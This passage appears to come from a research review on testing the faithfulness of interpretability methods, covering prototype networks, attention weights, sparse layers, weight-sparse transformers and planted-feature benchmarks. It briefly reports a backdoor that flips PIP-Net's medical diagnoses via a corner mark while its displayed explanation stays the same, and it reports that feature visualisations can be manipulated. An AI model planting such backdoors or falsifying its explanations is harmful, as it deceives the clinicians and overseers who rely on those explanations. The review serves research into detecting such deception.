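A shorter version of the paper, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), gives the same results as the average share of the similarity that remains, and adds a map of random values for comparison:

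| Prototypes | Built-in display | SmoothGrad × input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, whole photographs | 98% | 91% | 78% | 99% |
| ProtoPNet, cropped photographs | 39% | 37% | 31% | 77% |

ProtoTree's built-in display is hardly better than a random map at finding pixels that affect the score. The gap between the display and PRP is also too large to be due to chance. If one prototype is 0.5% of the total, ProtoTree had about 200 prototypes, and PRP's scores have a standard deviation of 28 points, so their average is uncertain by only about two points.

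The evidence against ProtoPNet's display is weaker. The display does far better than a random map and almost as well as SmoothGrad × input. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping the bird photographs makes the bird harder to miss. On uncropped photographs of cars, ProtoPNet's display left 46% of the similarity, compared with 31% for PRP and 60% for the random map.

The two models' percentages are not directly comparable, because ProtoPNet's score falls much faster than ProtoTree's when a near-perfect match becomes slightly worse. This may partly explain why ProtoTree's areas all lie so close to 200.

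So the deletion test gives good reason to prefer PRP to ProtoTree's display. Xu-Darme and colleagues also picked PRP for its deletion score and not because it cleared the model, so they avoided choosing a measure to fit a claim. But the deletion test does not establish that only 0.5% of the prototypes rely on background, for several reasons:

- Blackening PRP's chosen pixels left 78% of the similarity on average. The researchers had to delete about 7% of the image to bring it below 20%, so the top 2% of pixels is only a small part of what ProtoTree uses.
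- The criterion is lenient. A prototype with 94% of its selected pixels on a branch and 6% on the bird does not count as background.
- PRP might highlight birds whatever the prototype has learned, and the background table has no random network for comparison.
- SmoothGrad × input also beats the display in the deletion test, but it puts 17 times as many prototypes on background as PRP does.

The test supports the weaker conclusion that many of ProtoTree's apparent background prototypes probably also use the bird. How much they use the background remains unknown.

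### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered photographs to test whether a prototype's score depends only on the image part displayed for it. For each CUB test image, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew a box around the region where its enlarged similarity map was in the top 10%. They then changed only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each designed to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes would not affect it.

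They tested four models, including two relatives of ProtoPNet called TesNet and ProtoPool, and then tried to repair each one with a different training method:

| Model | Fall in score | Accuracy before and after | Fall in score, repaired | Accuracy before and after, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% | 1.7% | 76.5%, 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% | 0.1% | 82.6%, 81.5% |
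| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% | 8.4% | 81.2%, 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% | 1.7% | 82.9%, 78.0% |

Any fall in the score proves, without relying on a saliency map, that the score depends on something outside the box. The size of the fall is harder to interpret because the search selects the most damaging changes it can find, and these may never occur in ordinary photographs. A fall of 23.7% therefore does not mean that 23.7% of the evidence normally lies outside the box.

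The falls are also a poor guide to which model has the better display. ProtoTree's score falls much less than ProtoPNet's, but its accuracy drops by 12 points, compared with 8 for ProtoPNet. The models also calculate similarity differently, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that TesNet's good result comes mainly from its similarity function.

The repair passes each training image through the network twice, blacking out everything outside the highlighted region the second time, and penalises differences between the two similarity maps. It also covers random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise. In ProtoPNet, this almost eliminated the fall in the score without reducing accuracy on normal photographs. The repaired model may depend less on distant pixels, or it may be less sensitive to small changes anywhere. Making equally small changes inside the box would help distinguish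 these explanations.

Another way to repair the display is to use a network with a smaller receptive field. In tests by Sacha and colleagues, ProtoPNet's score fell by 23.7% with ResNet34 and by 7.0% with VGG16, though the VGG16 version was about five points less accurate. With the training repair added, the best VGG16 models reached about 75% accuracy and their scores fell by less than 3%. Sacha and colleagues think the smaller receptive field is the likely reason VGG16's scores fell less.

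But Xu-Darme and colleagues found signs of the opposite in a similar pair of networks. To bring ProtoPNet's similarity below 20%, they had to delete about 7% of the image with VGG19 but less than 2% with ResNet50. The area that strongly influences a score may be quite different from the area that can influence it. A firm limit on that area, like Saralajew and colleagues' 33 × 33 patches, avoids this uncertainty.

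### Shapley values as a replacement display

Wolf and colleagues kept ProtoPNet's prototypes but removed the logarithm from its similarity score. They replaced the display with approximate Shapley values, which divide the distance to a prototype among the pixels. They call an explanation faithful if it satisfies a list of axioms, and ProtoPNet's display fails several of them. For example, its values do not add up to the distance, as completeness requires, and it can highlight pixels that have no effect.

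Satisfying these axioms does not guarantee that the maps describe what the model computes. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also covers Shapley values.

In a deletion test, the new maps scored more than 1,000 times better than the display on every dataset and network. A more negative score means that deleting the highest-ranked pixels caused a larger increase in distance. On the bird photographs, the display scored −0.0004 and the Shapley values scored −3.7.

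Surprisingly, this gap is much larger than the one Xu-Darme and colleagues found for ProtoPNet. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference, since Wolf and colleagues measured distance directly, while ProtoPNet's usual score halves when the distance rises from 0 to 0.01. The test may also favour Shapley values, because they are computed by replacing pixels with a baseline, which is much like deleting them. Ju and colleagues found this kind of advantage in their sentiment classifier.

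Most of the new maps for birds cover the head, the body and large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that prototypes depend on most of the image, so showing only a small patch misrepresents them. This is consistent with the 0.5% from PRP, and would be even if the models were the same, because a prototype that used the bird and the background equally would pass the test of Xu-Darme and colleagues. Wolf and colleagues admit that the new maps are also harder to read, which removes much of the appeal of a prototype network.

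### When the match itself means little

A display could mark the right pixels and still mislead people about why two patches match. ProtoPNet measures similarity by the distance between lists of numbers, and two lists can be close even when the patches look different to a person. According to *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), Hoffmann and colleagues were the first to question prototype networks on these grounds, in 2021. They broke ProtoPNet's explanations with slightly altered images and with manipulated training data. Sacha and colleagues add that the explanations did not withstand JPEG compression, which hardly changes how a photograph looks.

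Baniecki and Biecek went further and gave a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a transformer. For each bird prototype, they searched the car photographs for the patch with the most similar list of numbers, put that list in its place and refitted the final layer. They did this for three versions of the model:

| Version of ProtoViT | Bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds | Cars |
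|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

The unfamiliar birds belong to species that are not in CUB. In the first two versions, replacing birds with cars lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. One model recognised a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembled a car headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

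High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. One possible reason is that the DeiT-Small model has 2,000 prototypes. An image's similarities to so many fixed points describe its position in the feature space quite precisely, whatever the points are. The final layer can learn to predict the species from that position.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". The experiment supports a narrower claim. The altered model does compare the auklet with the headlight, so the display shows the match correctly, but it does not show which property the two patches share. An ordinary model with bird prototypes has the same problem, which is harder to notice because a match between two black wings seems to need no explanation.

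People's reactions make the problem worse. Wolf and colleagues cite several studies in which people found explanations by example the easiest to understand. HIVE, a large study by Kim and colleagues (2022), compared how people use prototype explanations and Grad-CAM maps. Baniecki and Biecek cite it as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for whatever supports an expectation. Someone shown two patches as similar will look for a resemblance and may trust the prediction after finding one. User approval is therefore evidence that a display is plausible, but not that it is faithful.

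An attacker could exploit trust in the displayed patches. Baniecki and Biecek retrained the prototype network PIP-Net so that a small mark in the corner of a medical image would reverse its diagnosis while the displayed patches stayed almost the same. In one model for skin lesions, the mark changed the prediction in 91.0% of cases, while accuracy on unmarked images fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. The attack requires control over training. The display sometimes highlighted the mark, but when it did not, a doctor could not tell from the patches what had changed the diagnosis.

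## How have attention weights and sparse layers been checked?

In 2019, researchers compared the attention weights of text classifiers with gradients and found that the two often did not match. Their argument over what the mismatch meant was the first long dispute about this kind of check. Others later ran similar tests on sparse layers.

### Comparing attention with gradients

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained attention models on film reviews, medical notes, news articles and other texts. Most of the models had a recurrent encoder, which lets information about one word reach the vectors of others. For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with those from gradients and from leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time.

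They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order the same way. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings −1. A τ of 0.37 means that the rankings agree on about 68% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Here are some of the average values, using the positive class where a task has two classes:

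| Task | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Diabetes in medical notes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Chronic or acute anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The simple encoder processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder lowers the agreement between attention weights and gradients by mixing information between positions, and the last column fits this. But they held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, which partly guarantees the difference between the encoders. In the simple model, only one vector depends on a given word, so the word's gradient is its attention weight times another factor, and the two rankings are bound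 to be similar. In the recurrent model, changing one word alters many vectors, and the gradient sums all these effects. The low correlation may therefore show little more than that the recurrent encoder mixes information between words.

Long texts also contain many irrelevant words whose importance ranking is arbitrary, which lowers Kendall's τ. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should affect every comparison equally, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other considerably more than either agreed with attention.

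In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the model gave a large weight to "waste", but randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For this review, they found weights that favoured "was" and gave the same prediction. On a scale from 0 to 0.69, the difference between the original and new weights was close to the maximum for many texts. Notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are decisive.

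### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the attention layer, without tracing those vectors back to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to one, and reran the rest of the model. Their classifiers sorted reviews by rating and questions by topic. Some classifiers attended to words and then to sentences, and for these they removed whole sentences.

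Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the recurrent models, removing that sentence left the decision unchanged for at least 84% of documents on every dataset. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may each be enough to identify the class.

"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. It repeated this in other orders, including one based on the gradient with respect to each attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the cases where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order were at least 1.6 times as common as the cases where it needed more.

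The gradients in this experiment do not have to be accurate, because they are used only to choose a smaller set of vectors to remove. Rerunning the model then shows whether removing that set changes the decision. If the gradients were misleading, the search would find fewer small sets, making attention look better than it is. The remaining weakness is that removing many vectors and rescaling the rest may take the model out of distribution.

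The encoder made a large difference here too. With a recurrent encoder over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove most of the vectors before the decision changed. They needed fewer removals when each vector could draw on only two neighbours on either side, and far fewer with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### Can a real model have different attention?

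Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed Jain and Wallace's experiment with alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately, detached from the part of the network that computes them, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. The search also had a lot of freedom because an average film review has 179 words, which gave it 179 weights to adjust to reproduce a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

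Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word an equal weight. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. Shuffling weights that a model hardly needs will seldom change its predictions, so they dropped the hockey and baseball task, which had also produced the lowest correlations in the table above.

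Next, they trained complete models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. The differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, but they could still be large. One film-review model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.62 out of a maximum of 0.69.

Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. These are its F1 scores with different weights:

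| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful about the words, and that the alternatives are not equally good. The first conclusion is more about the data than the model. If one network's attention weights help a second network, they must pick out useful words, but the first network may have used those words differently or relied on others.

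The last row also supports Jain and Wallace. The film-review model trained to attend differently classifies as well as the original, but its weights are a worse guide to useful words than equal weights. Someone who read them as an explanation would be misled. This model required special training, but it has the same architecture as the original, so the architecture alone does not make attention weights trustworthy.

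### When the attribution methods disagree

Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments "convincing", and other researchers adopted them. For example, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) correlated attention with gradients but acknowledged that gradients are hard to interpret. Some papers then presented a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as evidence of improved attention. Jain and Wallace had themselves warned against treating gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth.

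Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and tested whether attribution methods would pass it themselves. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values on five language tasks. One model was recurrent, and the other was DistilBERT, a small transformer. Average values of τ, leaving out pairs of methods that are nearly the same algorithm, were:

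| | Recurrent model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with attribution methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On DistilBERT, the attribution methods agreed with one another even less than they agreed with attention. If low agreement disqualified an explanation, it would disqualify nearly all of them. Neely and colleagues conclude that correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. Several rankings may be equally faithful, and it is often unclear what the correct order would be. For instance, if two words together create a contradiction, neither is obviously more important.

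*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) repeats the argument with similar results. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) examined models that summarise news articles and found that attention and DeepLIFT agreed fairly well, while LIME was the outlier. Whether an explanation fails such a test can therefore depend on which others it is compared with.

The objection is strongest for transformers. For the recurrent model, Neely and colleagues found much the same pattern as Jain and Wallace. On film reviews, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed with each other at a τ of 0.65, while attention agreed with LIME at only 0.20 and with Integrated Gradients at 0.22. LIME does not use gradients, so a fault shared by all gradient methods cannot easily explain its agreement with Integrated Gradients. Attention does differ from both methods in these models, but the correlation alone cannot show that attention is the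 faulty explanation.

Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would use attention if gradients are the standard. They also argue that gradients are better suited to explaining a model's output, because a gradient covers the whole computation from words to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. However, they do not recommend a particular attribution method, and on DistilBERT a user who gave up attention would have to choose between methods that hardly agree.

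Several findings from 2019 come from rerunning or retraining models, so they do not depend on the correlation between attention and post-hoc attribution. Erasing the most attended vector often leaves the decision unchanged, and erasing a smaller set of vectors than attention suggests can change it. Real models can make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. The number of vectors that must be erased to change a decision also depends on how much the encoder mixes information across words.

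The results against attention as an explanation apply mainly to text classification, where attention often adds little. Bastings and Filippova point out that translation models get much worse when all attention weights are equal. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method failed to produce alternative attention weights for two other tasks, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative weights were also harder to obtain in classifiers trained to keep each vector close to its own word, as expected if mixing between positions is the main problem.

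### Does sparse attention help?

Ordinary attention uses the softmax function, which gives every word at least a small weight. Sparsemax can give words a weight of exactly zero, which leaves a reader with fewer words to consider. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax produces weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, while sparsemax produces 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, argue that this does not help, because the few remaining weights still apply to vectors that mix information from many words. They compared attention with gradients, both for the vectors and for the words themselves:

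| Model and task | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, film reviews | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Recurrent, newsgroup posts | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Recurrent, single sentences | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, newsgroup posts | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
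| Transformer, single sentences | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The very high values for vectors in the recurrent models are partly automatic. If a vector's weight is exactly zero, a tiny change to the vector has no effect, so its gradient is normally zero too. The same vectors then come last in both rankings.

Meister and colleagues report that sparsity weakens the link between attention and input words, which would make sparse attention a worse guide to which words matter than ordinary attention. When they measured word importance with gradients, its correlation with attention fell in four of six cases, but it rose sharply for recurrent models on single sentences. With leave-one-out instead of gradients, the correlation fell in three cases and rose in three, so the finding depends on the attribution method.

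They suggest that sparse attention may encourage a model to spread information over more vectors. They measure this by how evenly words influence each vector, again using gradients. Under sparsemax, this evenness fell slightly in five of six cases, whereas their suggestion implies it should rise. They also write that influence spreads over more words as attention gets sparser, but the negative correlations in the accompanying table mean that it becomes more concentrated.

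There is better support for the paper's more cautious conclusion, that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable without further evidence. This conclusion follows from the mixing of words, which Meister and colleagues also tested by retraining. Accuracy fell from 90% to 76% when they changed only the attention of a recurrent film-review model, but it stayed at 90% when they trained a new model to attend differently, probably because the new model had moved information to other vectors.

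Other researchers are more optimistic. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) finds that when a model was accurate but attended to the wrong part of its input, its attention was usually not sparse, and therefore proposes sparsity as a remedy. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes a trained model's attention sparse and reports simpler internal pathways. In one example, five attention components accounted for 80% of the attribution score linking the word "large" to the answer "small". This evidence again depends on attribution scores, so it supports the claim of simplicity only as far as those scores are faithful.

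### Sparse final layers

A sparse final layer avoids one difficulty of attention, because its weights apply directly to the output. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the features of a trained network and refitted only the last layer, with a penalty on large and non-zero weights. For a network trained on ImageNet, this cut the number of features per class from 2,048 to about 20.

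They then tested how much of the prediction the top features carry by limiting each layer to some of its features:

| Features available to the layer | Accuracy, standard layer | Accuracy, sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Ten with the largest weights per class | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

So a list of ten features describes the sparse layer well but the standard layer poorly. This comparison uses no attribution method because the final score is a weighted sum of features.

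The features have no names, so Wong and colleagues interpreted them with two post-hoc methods. LIME estimates which parts of an image or sentence activate a feature, and feature visualisation generates an artificial image that activates it as strongly as possible. A person's interpretation of the weights therefore depends on these methods, even though the weights themselves are exact.

Wong and colleagues tested the combination on people by showing each participant five features of an unnamed class, with their weights, and asking which of three photographs the model would match best to that class. Participants were right 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the standard layer, against 33.3% for guessing. The sparse result is good evidence that the pictures give some accurate information about the features, because participants had to predict the model's behaviour, not just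 judge whether an explanation looked sensible. The comparison with the standard layer is less informative, since five features are a large part of what the sparse layer uses for a class but a tiny part of what the standard layer uses.

Wong and colleagues used LIME to form hypotheses about language models, then tested them by changing the text. The developers of one toxic-comment detector had tried to stop it from treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. LIME's word lists suggested that the model now treated such words as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to comments that the model had classified as toxic changed the classification in 74.4% of cases, and in 62.2% of cases with the standard final layer. In the published examples the score only just crossed the threshold of 0.5, for instance from 0.52 to 0.49, so a high share of changed classifications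 need not mean a large effect.

A further test examined the sparse model's errors on ImageNet. Setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of them, which proves that those errors depended on that feature. Participants said that the feature's picture matched the misclassified photograph in about 70% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. The pictures are therefore plausible explanations of the errors, but participants could have seen a pattern in the photograph other than the one that activated the feature.

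### How far can feature visualisations be trusted?

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) devised a sanity check for feature visualisations. If an artificial image for "cat" shows how a network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units as photographs of cats do. They tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier, using a similarity scale on which two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The artificial images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

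Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualisations of the inputs that produce a unit's strongest and weakest responses guarantee very little about its behaviour. Suppose two units each take a single number between 0 and 1 and respond least at 0 and most at 1, so their visualisations are identical. If one stays near its minimum until 0.9 and the other is near its maximum from 0.1 onwards, an input of 0.5 will produce a low response in the first and a high response in the second. The proof covers neural networks in general, and it shows that a user who sees only these visualisations cannot reliably predict even whether a new input will produce a high or a low response. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with control over a network can make its visualisations display almost anything without noticeably changing how it classifies photographs.

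These results do not invalidate the 63% in Wong and colleagues' experiment, because the theorem describes the worst case and the sanity check examined an ordinary network. Wong and colleagues' visualisations come from a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, because such networks tend to have features that people recognise more easily. Visualisations may not work as well on another network. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

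### Weight-sparse transformers

Making one layer sparse doesn't make the rest of the network easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI therefore made the entire network sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

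"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. A circuit is a small set of internal units, and the connections between them, that performs a task. For each task, an algorithm learned which units it could freeze at their average activation over the training data while keeping the error below a target. At the same level of error, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

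The quotation-mark circuit has 12 units and nine connections. An early layer detects an opening quotation mark and records its type, and a later attention step copies the type to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit could do the task with everything else frozen, and that freezing the circuit itself severely damaged performance.

The first test is less independent than the second. The algorithm selected units by how well the model performed with the other units frozen, so the finished circuit was bound to pass a test of the same kind.

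More convincing evidence comes from a circuit that distinguishes nested lists from flat ones. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to misclassify a nested list as flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should cause the opposite error. Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the complete model, and both were correct. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. These failures had played no part in finding the circuit, and checking them required no attribution method.

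Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple. Some units have several functions, especially in harder tasks. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also say that freezing units at their average value is not a perfect test of faithfulness.

Later papers usually report two scores for a circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the first as

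faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit frozen, and ∅ is the model with every unit frozen. If M, C and ∅ score 0.9, 0.82 and 0.1, faithfulness is 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. The second score, completeness, measures the performance that remains when the circuit is frozen instead, and is ideally 0. Neither score tests whether a label such as "quote detector" is correct, so a circuit can have perfect faithfulness even if people misunderstand every unit in it.

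*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied scores of this kind to 16 circuits of 20 neurons each, from a model that completes simple stories. In 14 cases, the circuit alone gave the expected word at least 95% of its original probability. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. In some of the other five, the model evidently had a second route to the same word, so the circuit was a correct but incomplete explanation.

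*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports Gao and colleagues' findings at the level of single weights. It examined weights from models including one of theirs, and found that many of the non-zero weights had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary networks.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found no such benefit in image transformers made sparse by removing weights after training. Their circuits were slightly larger than those of the original network. Gao and colleagues' models were sparse during training and could adapt to that constraint, so the two results do not contradict each other.

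The same paper shows how much the freezing method can matter. In the original network, circuits contained about 20% of the units. With units frozen at their average, circuits in a network that had lost 90% of its weights were 1.46 percentage points larger than in the original. When the researchers instead froze each unit at its value for an image of another class, the difference shrank to 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from zero. For a network that had lost 70% of its weights, the difference was 0.70 points with averages and 1.09 with values from other images.

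## What can be learned from cases where the right explanation is known?

A researcher who already knows what a network uses can count how often an attribution method gets it wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues note that this is difficult to arrange, because it requires knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Researchers often settle for knowing less than that, and the available cases fall into three grades:

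| What the researcher controls | What this establishes | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The data: marked regions or generated images | Which features determine the correct answer | Whether the network uses those features |
| A planted feature, plus a test of the network's behaviour | That the network relies on this feature | What else the network uses |
| The network's weights, set by hand or compiled from a program | Every step of the computation | How to divide credit between features |

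The first row provides ground truth about the data, and the last about the model. A planted feature comes close to providing ground truth about the model if the behavioural test is strict enough.

### Playing cards with correct labels

*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* avoided the labelling errors in the CUB bird photographs by generating pictures of three playing cards. Each concept is one card, such as the four of clubs, and the label is the type of hand in three-card poker. A card counts as present only if it is visible. The concept bottleneck models (CBMs) predicted the cards with at least 99.9% accuracy.

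In one version of the data, the cards were random. Another balanced the six types of hand but still varied the cards. The third used only six fixed hands, so a pair was always the five of clubs, the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts. The researchers computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the card that matched the concept. An even spread would give 33%.

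| Network | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|
| CBM, random or balanced hands | 70–80% for most concepts |
| CBM, six fixed hands | Low for most concepts |
| Same architecture without concept training, balanced hands | 30–40% |

When the hands are fixed, a network can identify a card from a different card in the same hand. The five of clubs occurs only in the pair, so a network that recognises it can infer the other two cards. The maps for both of those cards highlighted the five of clubs. These maps could be correctly showing that the network's concepts of the two cards are badly grounded.

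The paper attributes the misplaced maps to cards that always appear together, such as the two and four of hearts. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the five of diamonds appears in three of the six hands, more than any other card, and its map still fell on the five of clubs. Because there are only six fixed hands, identifying the hand is enough to predict every card in it, so the network can use whichever card is easiest to recognise. This also inflated the five of clubs' own high share of relevance on the right card, since maps for other concepts fell there too.

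All these percentages depend on LRP. As with the same paper's chest X-rays, the contrast between networks is more convincing than any single map. The share of relevance on the correct card about doubled with concept training, and a method that only traced the printed symbols could not produce that change. The maps could still be wrong in detail. If 25% of the relevance falls on other cards, either the network uses those cards slightly or LRP has misplaced some of it.

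The researchers also ran a test that did not use maps. They trained small helper networks to predict every card from the CBM's score for one card, and compared the results with predictions from the true labels. The resulting impurity score is 0 if the CBM's scores contain exactly as much information about other cards as the labels do. It was 0.21 for random hands, 0.19 for balanced hands and 0.26 for fixed hands. Fixed hands were also the worst version in the maps, but the difference in impurity is small, and the fixed hands involve only 11 concepts instead of 52.

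### Words that decide the label

Gautam and colleagues' yellow square on stop signs was a planted feature, and the model's accuracy confirmed that it relied on the square. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, turned this idea into a procedure for text:

1. Insert special words, which occur nowhere else, into copies of real texts and let those words determine the label.
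2. Train a network on the real texts together with the altered copies.
3. Check that the network classifies new altered texts almost perfectly.
4. Check that a network trained only on the real texts does no better than chance on the same altered texts.
5. Count how many of the planted words an attribution method ranks at the top.

The third step shows that the network has learned the rule, and the fourth shows that no other words reveal the label. Networks trained with planted words were right at least 99.7% of the time, while those trained without them scored 50%.

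Bastings and colleagues tried three rules. A single word could determine the label, a word could count only if a second word was also present, or the order of two words could matter. They tested a recurrent network (LSTM) and a transformer (BERT). On short texts labelled by sentiment, the methods found these shares of the planted words:

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
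|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 95% | 50% | 51% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Input×Gradient | 100% | 76% | 92% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 100% | 72% | 83% | 29% | 58% | 31% |
| LIME | 100% | 84% | 85% | 98% | 88% | 77% |

The gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, and its success depended on how researchers reduced that list to one score. The results in the table come from treating the list as a vector and taking its length. Averaging the numbers instead cut the gradient's success on BERT to between 41% and 44%.

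Ordinary sentiment words might still influence these networks, in which case a method could be right to rank such a word highly. Bastings and colleagues addressed this by testing texts whose planted words contradicted the original label, and found very similar results. A network that follows the planted words against the rest of the text gives them more weight. However, all the figures come from a single training run.

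### Making the planted feature indispensable

A planted feature is useless for calibration if the network can do its task without it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) finds this fault in earlier datasets, including the one in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019). In that dataset, a foreground object may correlate with the label, but a network could classify the background perfectly without using the object, so an attribution method that gives the object no credit may be right.

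Zhou and colleagues remedied this by randomly reassigning the class labels on photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered every photograph in one class with a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue. Because the labels were random, only the alteration could predict the class, so the 70 of 100 networks that reached more than 95% accuracy must have used it.

A faithful map of such a network should put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region. SHAP, the best of five methods, put 69% there on average. The regions covered about 40% of the image, so a map that spread attribution evenly would have put about 40% there. The methods were also better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. A network can correctly classify a photograph because the watermark is missing, and a faithful map should then highlight the place where it would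 have been. The same weakness could affect tests of bird CBMs, because most of their concept labels mark an attribute as absent.

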